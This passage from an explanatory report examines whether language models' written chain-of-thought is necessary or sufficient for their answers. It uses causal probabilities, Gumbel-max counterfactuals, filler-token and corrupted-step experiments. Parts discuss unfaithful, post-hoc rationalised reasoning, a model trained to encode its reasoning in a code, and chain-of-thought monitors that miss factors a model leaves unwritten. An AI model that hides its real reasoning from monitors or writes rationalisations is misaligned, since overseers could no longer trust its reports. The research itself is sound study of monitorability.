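The lowest and highest values are again Tian and Pearl's bounds. If the 100 questions always get the same answers, a researcher could get an exact figure instead of a range by asking every question both ways. More runs wouldn't narrow the range for one question with random draws, because they would only give more precise estimates of the 0.9 and 0.6 rates. The pairing matters unless one of the rates is 0 or 1, as in the table of contrasts above, where the model always answered 408 with its steps.

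Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, derived general formulas that give the 0.30 and the 0.36. They compared two models on a question with two possible one-token answers, but the same algebra applies to one model in two conditions. If the success rates are p and p′, with p′ > p, the probability that only the better condition succeeds is p′ − p when the draws are shared and p′(1 − p) when they are independent.

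They argue for sharing the draws because two identical copies of a model, run independently, will disagree on some questions by chance, and a comparison should not count this as a difference between them. The same argument applies to reasoning. If the reasoning has no effect and the model succeeds in 60% of runs with or without it, independent draws give a PNS of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Shared draws give 0, which is surely the better figure.

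On the other hand, the shared-order pairing excludes any run in which the reasoning spoiled a right answer. This is the monotonicity assumption applied to runs of one question, and no experiment on the two rates could show it to be false. The choice of pairing can also affect conclusions. Corvelo Benz and colleagues ranked six models by how often a judge preferred their answers to 500 user questions. An 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 tied for first place with a compressed copy of itself under independent draws, but ranked first alone under shared draws.

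### Gumbel-max counterfactuals

To reuse the draws from an actual run, a researcher needs to specify how random numbers select a token. Chatzi and colleagues use the *Gumbel-max* rule:

chosen token = the t with the largest log p(t) + U(t)

Here p(t) is the probability the model gives to token t, and U(t) is a random number drawn separately for each token from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. The rule selects each token with exactly the probability the model gave it. According to Corvelo Benz and colleagues, PyTorch, a software library that many language models run on, samples this way by default. To find out what would have happened with different reasoning, the researcher changes the text, has the model compute new probabilities, and applies the old random numbers to them.

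The question with rates of 0.9 and 0.6 can serve as an example if we assume that the answer is one token and the only wrong answer is 398. In one run, the random numbers are 0.2 for 408 and 1.2 for 398. With reasoning, the totals are log 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.09 for 408 and log 0.1 + 1.2 = −1.10 for 398, so the model answers 408. Without reasoning, they are log 0.6 + 0.2 = −0.31 and log 0.4 + 1.2 = 0.28, so it answers 398, which means the reasoning was necessary in this run. Over all possible random numbers, the probability that the model answers 408 with reasoning and 398 without it is 0.30, as under shared-order pairing.

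Chatzi and colleagues tried the method on stories. Llama 3 wrote a sad story about a Captain Lyra, and they changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model regenerate the rest. The new version diverged from the original after a few words when they used new random numbers, but followed it for a few sentences before ending happily when they reused the old ones. They also replaced single tokens in the answers to 2,000 user prompts, and the continuations stayed closer to the original answers when they reused the random numbers.

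Often nobody has saved the random numbers. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) shows how to reconstruct plausible ones from the text. The token that appears in the text must have had the largest total. The method draws a value for that total, draws totals for the other tokens from distributions cut off at that value, and subtracts the log-probabilities to get the random numbers. Many sets of numbers fit the same text, so the method gives a probability instead of a single counterfactual. For a run that reached 408 with reasoning, the probability that it would have failed without reasoning is PN = 0.30 / 0.90 = 0.33.

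These figures depend on the Gumbel-max rule, and other rules that produce the same probabilities can give different figures. One alternative places the tokens end to end on a line from 0 to 1, gives each a length equal to its probability, and picks the token where a single random number lands. Suppose the model's wrong answer is 398 without reasoning and 418 with it. This rule gives a PNS of 0.40 if the tokens are in the order 398, 408, 418, but 0.30 if 408 comes first. This dependence on an arbitrary order is a good reason to avoid the rule. Gumbel-max does not depend on the order, and gives about 0.34 here. This is above 0.30 because the two wrong answers are different, so a large random number for 418 can make the model wrong with reasoning when it would have been right without it.

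Supporters of Gumbel-max cite a property called *counterfactual stability*. Roughly, the chosen token can change only if the intervention multiplies some other token's probability by a larger factor than the chosen token's. Chatzi and colleagues give the example of a model that picks A when A has probability 0.6 and B has 0.4. If the probabilities become 0.7 and 0.3, it must still pick A. Ravfogel and colleagues describe stability as a generalisation of monotonicity. They acknowledge that other rules are also stable, but prove that Gumbel-max is the only possible rule if each token has a fixed score and the sampler adds independent noise from one common distribution, then picks the token with the highest total. They justify these assumptions, which the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927 for human choices, mainly by precedent and simplicity.

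Stability also lowers PN. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that these counterfactuals always make the original token more likely than in a fresh run. In the two-answer example, a run that reached 408 with reasoning has a 0.67 chance of reaching it without reasoning, compared with 0.60 for a new run. PN is therefore 0.33, whereas independent draws would give 0.40. Chatzi and colleagues add that common settings that exclude unlikely tokens can break the guarantee of stability, though in their tests the continuations stayed close to the original.

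A contrast that removes the whole chain creates a further difficulty. Chatzi and colleagues attach each set of random numbers to a position in the output. The answer may be the 200th token with reasoning and the first without it, so the two answers use different random numbers. The result is then likely to be closer to independent pairing. Corvelo Benz and colleagues similarly found that sharing random numbers made practically no difference when they compared very different models.

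If a system uses Gumbel-max and someone has saved its random numbers, the counterfactual for a single run is a fact about that system, but it depends partly on the sampler. Two companies could run the same model with different samplers and get different values of PN for identical transcripts. A researcher interested only in the model can report the two success rates and the range of PN they allow, which is 0.33 to 0.44 in this example.

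### Testing how models judge causes

Some researchers instead use PN and PS to test whether a model understands causes in the world. González and Nori asked models whether each number in their divisibility example is divisible by 6, and whether it would be if it were divisible by 3. GPT-4's answers implied a PN of 0.984 and a PS of 0.505, close to the true values of 1 and 0.50. In a smaller test with numbers up to 50, the older GPT-3.5 Turbo answered the direct questions almost perfectly but got more than a quarter of the counterfactual ones wrong.

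Hüyük, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback*, noticed that errors can cancel out in such averages. A model might answer that an odd number would become divisible by 6 if it were made divisible by 3, and that an even number would not. It would be wrong about every number that isn't already divisible by 3, yet its PS would still be about 0.50. They therefore check necessity and sufficiency case by case and count how often the model gets them wrong.

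In these tests the cause is divisibility by 3 and the model is the judge, whereas in tests of faithfulness the cause is the model's own written reasoning. A model could judge every number correctly and write out an explanation each time without its answers depending on anything it wrote.

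## Necessity: would the answer have changed without the reasoning?

A whole chain of reasoning was necessary for an answer if the model would not have given that answer without writing the chain. Suppose a model answers 408 after writing two lines of reasoning and 398 without them. The lines were necessary, but this comparison does not show why. The model may have needed extra tokens of any kind, because each one gives it more computation before it answers. It may have needed the content of the lines, the partial products 340 and 68, in any wording. Or it may have needed the exact text, for example because the word choice encoded information.

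Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots or with a paraphrase helps distinguish these claims. Dots supply tokens without content, so a model that needs only tokens will do as well with dots. A paraphrase keeps the content and changes the words, so a model that needs only the content will do as well with a paraphrase. People who read the reasoning mostly hope that the model needed the content. If dots would have worked as well, readers can learn little from the lines about 340 and 68 about how the model multiplied. If a paraphrase would not have worked, the lines contained something the model needed that readers could not see.

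### The 2023 experiments

Lanham and colleagues used all of these contrasts on an assistant model with 175 billion parameters. They took eight sets of multiple-choice questions and sampled 100 chains of reasoning for each question, most of them three to six sentences long. In one test, they cut each chain off after every sentence and had the model answer from what remained. In another, a second model rewrote one sentence to include a mistake, and the original model continued from there. They scored each test by, roughly, the share of altered chains that led to a different answer from the original:

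| Questions | Score when cut short | Score with a mistake added | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
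| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The reasoning changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time on the three science sets and more than 60% of the time on AQuA. Gains in accuracy did not reliably show how often the reasoning changed answers. On LogiQA, reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, yet it changed answers more often than on any other set except AQuA. It must have changed about as many answers from right to wrong as from wrong to right, or replaced wrong answers with other wrong ones.

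To test whether extra tokens alone would help, Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with dots, up to the length of the longest chain they had sampled for the question. Accuracy did not rise, and on some sets, such as TruthfulQA, it fell slightly. To test whether the exact wording mattered, they had a model paraphrase the beginning of each chain without seeing the question, and the original model then wrote the rest. They paraphrased only the beginning because the last steps almost always state the answer. Accuracy stayed nearly the same. So when this model needed its reasoning, it seems to have needed the content rather than the extra tokens or the exact wording.

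Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes, checking how often each gave the same answer with and without reasoning. On seven of the eight question sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. On addition problems, reasoning made less difference as models got larger and sums got easier. They concluded that people who want faithful reasoning may have to use a model less capable than the best available. This conclusion assumes that reasoning is less faithful when the model doesn't need it.

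The blogger nostalgebraist, in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, objects to this assumption and to the test with added mistakes. In nostalgebraist's analogy, a machine takes control of your voice and makes you say that everyone in France speaks Italian, then lets you finish the sentence "The language most commonly spoken in Paris is". If you truthfully say "French", the test counts your stated reasoning as unfaithful. Larger models find more questions this easy, so they ignore more of the mistakes planted in their reasoning. Lanham and colleagues had already suggested this explanation for the effect of size. So a model that corrects a planted mistake may still rely on its own reasoning when nobody tampers with it.

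### What dots can and can't replace

Dots help many newer models. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) tested two large models with public weights, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. When the models had to solve small systems of equations without written reasoning, adding dots or similar filler between the question and the answer raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. Filler placed before the question did not help, presumably because the model had not yet seen the question.

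Brauer and colleagues then translated the networks' internal states into the tokens they most resemble, and found the intermediate values of the calculation at the positions of the dots. They also copied the internal states at the dots from one system of equations into another that had the same arithmetic but a different intermediate value. This changed the model's answer in 35% of cases, and in 6% it produced the answer to the other system. So the answers depended on calculations that the model carried out over the dots and that a reader could not see.

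Not every gain from filler has this explanation. Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 models on three tasks and found gains of up to 13 percentage points, but the most helpful filler varied with the model and the task. When one Qwen model did multiplication without worked examples in its prompt, filler still helped after the researchers stopped the filler tokens from drawing on any earlier text, so the filler can't have contained a calculation about the question. It may have changed how the model distributed its attention.

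Filler also fell short of written reasoning, partly because of how these networks work. A language model has a fixed number of layers, and at each layer a token can draw only on what the layer below has calculated for it and for earlier tokens. A chain of calculations in which each needs the result of the last must therefore move up one layer at a time. The Qwen model has 94 layers, so such a chain can have at most 94 steps before the model produces a token, however many dots it is given. As nostalgebraist puts it, dots make a single pass wider, but they do not let the model do more steps in sequence. If the model writes down an intermediate result, however, that result re-enters at the bottom layer, and the model can put it through another 94. With 100 written tokens, a chain could pass through about 9,500 layers.

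When a problem has no shortcut and is long enough, a model needs to write down intermediate results as it goes, and filler dots cannot replace them. Cryptographers build "time-lock" puzzles from one such problem, repeated squaring, because they know no way to skip the intermediate results. Baherwani and colleagues cite 2024 work by Merrill and Sabharwal, and by Li and colleagues, showing that written reasoning expands what these models can compute, particularly on serial problems. Other problems can be split into parts that the model works on at the same time. On some of these, *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that filler can match written reasoning, though the small networks in its experiments needed special training to use it.

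The internal states that Brauer and colleagues examined fit this account. When DeepSeek V3 solved the equations with no filler, the intermediate values appeared at the answer position in successively higher layers. With dots as filler, the values appeared in the same layer order but were spread across the dots. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. Filler computation therefore looked more like an ordinary single pass spread over more positions than like a written derivation.

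The theory does not imply that the two lines about 17 × 24 are necessary. A network can calculate 17 × 20 and 17 × 4 at the same time and then add the results, which needs little depth. The theory also does not determine whether a given model needs its reasoning for a given question, because that depends on how many layers the model has and what it has learned to do with them.

### How much models can do without writing

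Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, forced models to answer 907 fairly easy competition mathematics problems immediately. One problem was to count the ways the police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved this by writing only the answer, though its prompt repeated the problem five times. Under the same conditions, it solved about half of the problems that it estimated would take a strong high-school competitor three to four minutes.

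Over the whole set, Opus 4.5 got 45.2% right with no reasoning, 51.0% when the prompt also counted from 1 to 300, and 90.6% with up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning. Counting to 3,000 gave 50.2%, so the gap was not due to too little filler. By Tian and Pearl's bounds, between 50% and 60% of the answers that Opus 4.5 got right with reasoning would have been wrong with neither reasoning nor filler. If counting to 300 replaces the reasoning, the range is 44% to 54%. For this model and these problems, most of the benefit of reasoning came from something that filler tokens could not provide, but the model would also have got many of the answers right without reasoning or filler.

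This ability is recent. On a set of arithmetic problems with five to seven operations each, GPT-3.5 got 6.7% right without reasoning, compared with 46.8% for Opus 4.5. Adding filler that counted to 100 made no difference to GPT-3.5 but raised Opus 4.5 to 58.7%. The same filler lowered the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 53.2% to 31.8%, while repeating the problem ten times raised it from 53.2% to 68.3%. A researcher who tried only filler on Gemini 3 Pro might have concluded that extra tokens could not help it.

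*Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) reports that frontier models still do much better with written reasoning than without it, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra works out elementary steps internally and writes down only the crucial ones. If so, such a model may need most of what it writes, even though the text leaves out more of its work.

Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way to estimate how much work a model can do without writing. It builds on a definition by Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in which opaque serial depth is the longest path through a model's calculations that does not pass through anything a person can interpret, such as written tokens. Running some layers repeatedly before each token, as in recurrent depth, would lengthen this path.

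### Scoring necessity

*Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* turns the comparison into a score for a single chain. Let p be the probability that the model gives its answer after its own reasoning, and p₀ the probability that it gives the same answer after an instruction not to reason. The necessity score is

Nec = (log p − log p₀) / −(log p + log p₀).

The score ranges from −1 to 1. It is zero when the reasoning makes no difference and approaches 1 when the answer would be almost impossible without it. It uses whatever answer the model gave, right or wrong, which suits a measure of faithfulness.

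The score is not an estimate of PN, and the two can rank cases differently. If the reasoning raises the probability of 408 from 0.60 to 0.90, the score is 0.66. If it raises it from 0.90 to 0.99, the score is 0.83, even though the reasoning could have changed the answer to 408 in at most one run in ten. The score depends on the ratio of the two logarithms, which grows very large when p is close to 1, so a high score may reflect no more than a slight increase in an already confident model's confidence.

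Two companion scores use the same formula but change the comparison. *Substantivity* replaces the reasoning with reasoning of the same length about an unrelated task, so it tests whether the answer depended on the content. *Paraphrasability* uses a reworded version of the reasoning and reverses the sign, so a negative score means the answer depended on the original wording.

To check the scores, the researchers trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, to have particular faults. One version wrote its reasoning in a code. The paraphrasability score detected this, though on one of the three tasks the signal weakened later in training. Another version learned to write about an unrelated puzzle before answering the question. Such a model can still get a good necessity score, because it may need the tokens even though their content is irrelevant. The substantivity score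 detected this fault. A third version received the correct answer in its prompt and then wrote reasoning for it, and its necessity score fell, as intended.

That last case is easy because the answer was still in the prompt after the researchers removed the reasoning. In ordinary use, a model that doesn't need its written reasoning has to work out the answer internally, and nobody knows in advance which answers it can reach that way. The researchers also acknowledge that some models may do badly without reasoning merely because their training rarely omitted it, which would make the reasoning look more necessary than it is.

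### Must faithful reasoning be necessary?

Lanham and colleagues treat an answer that doesn't change as a warning sign about the reasoning. A stronger version of this view would hold that reasoning can't be faithful unless the answer needed it:

1. If the model would have given the same answer without its reasoning, the reasoning made no difference to the answer.
2. Something that made no difference to the answer was not the reason for it.
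3. Reasoning that was not the reason for the answer may be a rationalisation, meaning a justification for an answer that the model had already settled on.
4. Therefore, a reader can't trust reasoning that the model did not need.

The first premise is true only if "difference" refers to which answer the model gave. Suppose the model adds 340 and 68 when it has written them down, but recalls the product when it has not. The answer is 408 both times, yet the written lines determined how the model reached it. Philosophers call this preemption. It also undermines the second premise, because when the model used the lines, they were surely the reason for its answer. The two premises are more plausible if the model would have calculated the answer the same way with or without the lines.

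The third premise is true only because of the word "may". A model that had settled on 408 before writing anything could still write steps that it never used. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave its inaccurate account of how it added 36 and 59 when asked to explain, but a model could write the same kind of text before an answer. A model that has already settled on an answer could also write steps that accurately describe how it got there.

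The conclusion is therefore too strong. If unneeded reasoning may be a rationalisation, a reader needs other evidence before trusting it, but doesn't yet have grounds to reject it. Lanham and colleagues make the weaker claim that there is "no strong reason to believe" that reasoning is faithful if it doesn't change the answer, and they add that it could still be faithful. A ship's log has no effect on the ship's course, but it can be accurate, and people trust it because they know how sailors keep logs. With a language model, readers lack similar evidence about what produced the text.

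### One hidden process behind both

nostalgebraist describes how unneeded reasoning could be accurate. Tests of necessity usually assume that the question leads to the reasoning and the reasoning leads to the answer. But a single hidden process might produce both:

written reasoning ← hidden process → answer

Suppose the model calculates 17 × 20 and 17 × 4 internally as soon as it reads the question. It then writes out both products, but uses its internal results to answer 408. If a researcher removes the written products, the answer stays the same, so PN is zero even though they report exactly what the model did. nostalgebraist expects this on very easy questions, where the reasoning and the answer both report what the model worked out in its first pass.

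Brauer and colleagues found some evidence for this possibility. When DeepSeek V3 solved equations without written reasoning, its internal states contained the same intermediate values that it wrote down when it reasoned in writing. So for equations it could solve either way, a written derivation would list values that the model also calculates without writing them down. This doesn't prove that the same process produced the written values.

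The objection is weaker for hard problems. If a problem needs more sequential steps than the model has layers, the model cannot have completed the calculation in a single pass. It could have repeated some of the work internally, since later passes can use the internal states of earlier ones. But each layer can use only states from the layer below, so a result from the top layers can return to the bottom only as written text, and the text must have carried some of the results.

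Where the objection applies, testing for necessity can't settle whether the reasoning is faithful. The answer stays the same when a researcher removes the reasoning, whether that reasoning was an accurate report or a rationalisation. Telling the two apart requires evidence about the hidden process, such as a comparison between the written steps and the values inside the network.

### What necessary reasoning offers a reader

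Written reasoning tells a reader more about how a model reached its answer if the model needed that reasoning. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, attribute the main argument for this to Emmons and colleagues. If a model could not have reached its answer without the reasoning, the reasoning can't be a rationalisation of an answer it already had. nostalgebraist adds that once a long calculation has used up the model's layers, it can continue only through the written tokens, where a person can look for it.

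METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer (*June August 2025 progress report*, 2025). It found that when a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, the reasoning almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to tell that the model was using it.

However, Bürger and colleagues found that a model can need its reasoning to reach an answer even when that reasoning leaves out a factor that influenced the answer. This can happen when the model needs the reasoning for one part of a task but not for the part that interests the reader. In one of their examples, a model has to write out the conversion of laboratory values into familiar units to diagnose a patient, but it takes the patient's age into account in a single pass, without writing about it.

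Bürger and colleagues therefore distinguish between needing the reasoning to reach the answer and needing it to process the particular factor the reader wants to know about. Even in the second case, the factor may slightly influence many steps without being the subject of any of them. They expect the text to become a reliable guide when the model has to spend many consecutive passes mainly on that factor, but add that a model could, in principle, write unrelated tokens during those passes.

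## Sufficiency: does the reasoning produce the answer by itself?

A model can need its written reasoning and still rely on something that the reasoning leaves out. Researchers look for such gaps by asking whether the reasoning is enough to produce the answer by itself. "Enough" can mean at least four things, and reasoning can be enough in one sense but not another.

| Sense of "sufficient" | Test | Does whoever answers see the question? |
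|---|---|---|
| Probability of sufficiency (PS) | Take the cases that the model gets wrong without the reasoning, and see how many it gets right with it | Yes |
| Success rate | Insert the reasoning and see how often the model answers correctly | Yes |
| Inference by a reader | Show the reasoning to a person or another model, and see whether they can work out the answer | No |
| Screening off, or completeness | Keep the reasoning fixed, change the question, and see whether the model's answer stays the same | Yes, but an altered one |

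### PS and the success rate

PS covers only the cases that the model gets wrong without its reasoning, while the success rate covers all cases. Suppose a model answers the same 95 of 100 questions correctly with or without its reasoning. The success rate with reasoning is 0.95, even though the model would have reached those answers anyway. PS is 0 because the reasoning fixed none of the five failures.

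Researchers sometimes define PS and then measure the success rate. Yu and colleagues define the PS of a chain as Pearl does, for cases in which the model answered wrongly with different reasoning or none, but their algorithm sets PS to 1 if the chain leads to the correct answer and to 0 if it does not. A PS of 1 is right for a chain that always leads to the correct answer, because the chain would also do so in the cases the model got wrong. But one success doesn't show that a chain always succeeds. A PS of 1 also doesn't guarantee success. In the earlier example where reasoning makes ten correct answers wrong, PS is 1 and the success rate is 0.90.

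The two measures can rank tasks differently. When Bao and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5's own reasoning with correct worked solutions, its accuracy rose from 45.4% to 63.8% on multiplication but fell from 78.2% to 76.8% on addition. By success rate, the solutions were more sufficient for addition. But they must have corrected at least a third of the multiplication problems that GPT-3.5 had got wrong, while they may have corrected none of the addition problems it had got wrong.

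Giving GPT-3.5 correct solutions to GSM8K, a set of school word problems, raised its accuracy from 74.2% to 100%, so PS was 1. However, GSM8K's solutions usually finish by calculating the answer, so GPT-3.5 may have just copied it.

### Reasoning that states its own answer

Copying is an even bigger problem when the test is whether a reader can infer the answer. Suppose a model writes, "17 is a prime number. 24 is even. So the answer is 408." The text passes the test because anyone who reads it can report 408, although nothing in it supports that answer. Any other reasoning that ends by stating its answer also passes, however bad its steps are.

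*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* therefore deletes the answer wherever it appears in the reasoning. It then gives the remaining text to another model, GPT-4o mini, once with the question and once without. If GPT-4o mini gives the same answer both times, the reasoning counts as sufficient. For example, "340 + 68 = 408" becomes "340 + 68 =", which a reader can still complete, but the remarks about 17 and 24 don't lead a reader to the answer. A stricter version also deletes restatements of the question, because a reader who found the question in the reasoning could solve it from scratch.

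The paper calls its measure permissive because a reader can often reach the answer even if some steps are missing. The measure can also be too strict. Suppose the model wrote "17 × 4 = 58" and then "340 + 58 = 398". A reader who hasn't seen the question would answer 398, but one who has might notice the error and answer 408. The measure would then count the reasoning as insufficient because the two answers differ, even though the reasoning clearly leads to the model's answer.

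Other tests need similar precautions. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) forces answers from selected steps and samples five completions for each selection. It also looks for single steps that are sufficient and contain the boxed final answer, because such shortcuts undermine the measure. The sufficiency prompt in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tells the model to judge a film review "Based ONLY on" one step of reasoning, but then supplies the review. A model could answer from the review alone, so a correct answer does not show that the step was enough.

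Training a model to give right answers does not reliably make its reasoning sufficient for a reader. *Outcome Rewards* trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 40 kinds of puzzle and math problem, rewarding only its final answers. By the GPT-4o mini measure, sufficiency fell on 17 of the 40. On a task about rearranging grids of numbers, for instance, accuracy improved, but the reasoning shrank to vague plans that never showed the grid changing.

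This is probably because the model did not need to reason in writing on these tasks. Where its reasoning ended up both insufficient and unimportant to its answers, a copy trained to answer directly did about as well. On eight of the worst tasks, the model's sufficiency score reached about 0.65 when the researchers first trained it on 64 worked explanations, compared with less than 0.1 when they did not.

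Even reasoning that passes a well-designed reader's test may have played no part in the answer. Jia and colleagues point out that sufficiency in this sense shows only that the reasoning contains the relevant information, not that the model relied on it.

### When the question adds nothing

Screening off concerns the model's own use of the text: the question affects the answer only through what the model has written. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, gave this idea a precise form by training very small networks on lines such as

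2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96.

The arithmetic wraps around at 97, so −1 becomes 96. Call the question q and the written step r. Let f(q) be the correct answer to the question and g(r) the correct value of the step. Then:

- A model reasons *stepwise* if it answers g(r) for every combination of q and r.
- A model *skips the step* if it answers f(q) for every combination of q and r.

The words "every combination" matter because f(q) and g(r) are equal whenever the step is right. Both kinds of model answer 96 to the line above, so correct transcripts can't show which kind a model is. To find out, a researcher has to change the step so that it no longer matches the question. If the step becomes "50 − 19", a stepwise model answers 31, while a model that skips the step still answers 96.

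The networks' behaviour depended on how often the written steps in their training data were wrong. When the steps had no errors, the networks could have fitted the data perfectly by reasoning stepwise or by working directly from the question, and they learned to reason stepwise. The researchers think this is because a step involves one operation and a question involves two. When errors were common enough, the networks learned to ignore the steps and work from the question.

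In one run, with errors in 1% of questions and 10% of steps, a network started out reasoning stepwise and ended up skipping the step. In between, it gave the shared answer when the two methods agreed, and spread its probability almost evenly over all 97 numbers when they conflicted.

Bao and colleagues tested for screening off in full-sized models by keeping the reasoning fixed and changing the instruction. In one version, they added a hint that favoured a wrong answer. The hint lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on addition from 76.8% to 19.8% even when the model was given correct working, so the reasoning alone did not determine the answer. The hint had no effect on GSM8K. Across four models and six tasks, the answer seemed to depend on the reasoning alone in only 4 of the 24 combinations. In 10, it depended on both the reasoning and the instruction.

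The count of 4 is rough. Bao and colleagues treated an effect as absent if it was not statistically significant, which makes screening off easier to find in small sets of questions. A hint that lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by 2.5 points on a logic task with 204 questions did not count as an effect, but a drop of 1.7 points on another logic task with 600 questions did. Rewording an instruction or adding a hint is also a milder change than substituting a different question, which Wang and colleagues' definition would require.

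### Unneeded reasoning and misleading reasoning

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested each of five small models from Google and Alibaba with its reasoning removed and with its reasoning replaced by wrong reasoning. They used four tasks with two possible answers. One task was to spot anachronisms, such as a man speaking into his iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima.

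For each model and task, they took 50 questions that the model had answered correctly after reasoning. To test removal, they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis and had the model answer immediately. To test substitution, they had GPT-5 make small edits to the model's own reasoning, such as adding a "not", so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it.

Removing the reasoning changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The two exceptions, at 52% and 32%, both involved judging whether statements about sports were plausible. Substitution usually changed more answers. On the anachronism task, the results were:

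| Model | Answers changed by removing the reasoning | Answers changed by substituting wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 4% | 52% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2% | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 14% | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 10% | 78% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 6% | 78% |

These figures correspond closely to PN and PS. The removal column estimates PN for the model's own reasoning, comparing it with an ellipsis. The substitution column estimates PS, but for the edited reasoning and the wrong answer. Each case began without either the edited reasoning or the wrong answer, and the researchers then supplied the reasoning to see whether the wrong answer followed. For Qwen 2.5 7B, PN is therefore about 0.06 and PS about 0.78.

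When there are only two possible answers, a model merely confused by strange text would also change about half of its answers. The 52% for Gemma 2 2B could be guesswork, but 78% is hard to explain that way.

Cox and colleagues conclude that the models form an answer early but hold it "defeasibly", meaning that later text can override it. They could also predict most final answers on this task from a model's internal state just before it began to reason. So a low PN does not show that what a model writes cannot affect its answer. The models rarely needed their own reasoning because it agreed with an answer they already had, but text that disagreed could change that answer.

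Substitution had much less effect on other tasks. It changed between 10% and 38% of answers about whether an action was socially acceptable. Wrong reasoning may have more effect on questions of fact, such as when a device was invented, because the question doesn't contain the information needed to check it.

### Corrupting one step

An arithmetic question usually contains what the model needs to catch a mistake. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, changed one step in reasoning that had led to a correct answer, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. They sorted the results into three types. In a *bypass*, the model carries on as if the step had been right. In a *self-correction*, it points out the problem, for example by writing "wait, the problem says 3, not 7". In *error propagation*, it follows the bad step and ends with a wrong answer.

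For Google's Gemma-2-9B, over 21,238 continuations, the results were:

| Questions | Accuracy before any corruption | Bypass | Self-correction | Propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The corrupted step was more often sufficient for a wrong answer on questions the model found harder. Jia and Mu had changed numbers in GSM8K and inserted misleading sentences elsewhere, so they checked that the kind of corruption did not explain this pattern. Propagation rose to 64.5% when they changed numbers in the multi-step arithmetic problems of BIG-Bench Hard, but was only 6.5% when they put misleading sentences into GSM8K. Errors planted a quarter of the way through spread more often than those planted three quarters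 of the way through (33.5% versus 22.5%), partly because more steps remained for the error to affect.

The figure of 40.9% is probably too high. Two people labelled a random sample by hand and found propagation in 24% of the BIG-Bench Hard cases, compared with 44% under the original labels. The original scoring had often misread correct answers that were words or option letters. The hand labels gave 15% for MMLU and 0% for GSM8K, so the order of the three sets did not change. Misreading is less likely to affect the arithmetic result, because its answers are whole numbers.

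The distinction between bypass and self-correction is even less certain. Jia and Mu used another model to classify cases as one or the other, and the share it classed as bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% depending on how they worded its instructions.

Llama-3.1-8B was less accurate than Gemma on all three sets and followed corrupted steps more often, in 12.4%, 62.8% and 65.5% of cases. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model of similar size trained specifically for reasoning, followed them in only 5.1%, 2.7% and 16.8% of cases. Its training may have taught it to check its work. All three models are small, and these rates may not hold for larger ones.

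### When the opening steps are enough

Forced answers can also show *prefix sufficiency*, which is whether the first part of a chain, called a prefix, is enough to produce the answer. If it is, the remaining steps were unnecessary, because the model would have given the same answer without them. For a model that always gives the same answer after its full reasoning, prefix sufficiency and the PN of the remaining steps add up to 1, when PN is measured against answering immediately after the prefix. If the model gives that answer 95% of the time after the prefix, the remaining steps have a PN of 0.05.

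Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, measured prefix sufficiency in 1,880 correct chains of reasoning from four models. They forced an answer after each step and found the smallest number of steps, k*, that gave the correct one. The redundancy of a chain with N steps is then

ρ = 1 − k*/N.

In one example, a model had to find a + b, given that log x² is defined for x < a or x > b. It wrote 86 steps but could answer from the first alone, which established that x could be anything except zero. So k* was 1 and ρ was 1 − 1/86, or 98.8%. In the other 85 steps, the model repeated the argument, considered which base of logarithm was meant, and returned to the same answer. In another example, a conversion between number bases, the model needed all 45 of its steps, so ρ was zero.

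Average redundancy ranged from 61% to 93% across four models and two sets of mathematics problems. In six of the eight combinations of model and problem set, the first step was enough for at least half of the chains. On the hardest problems, average redundancy was still between 46% and 85%.

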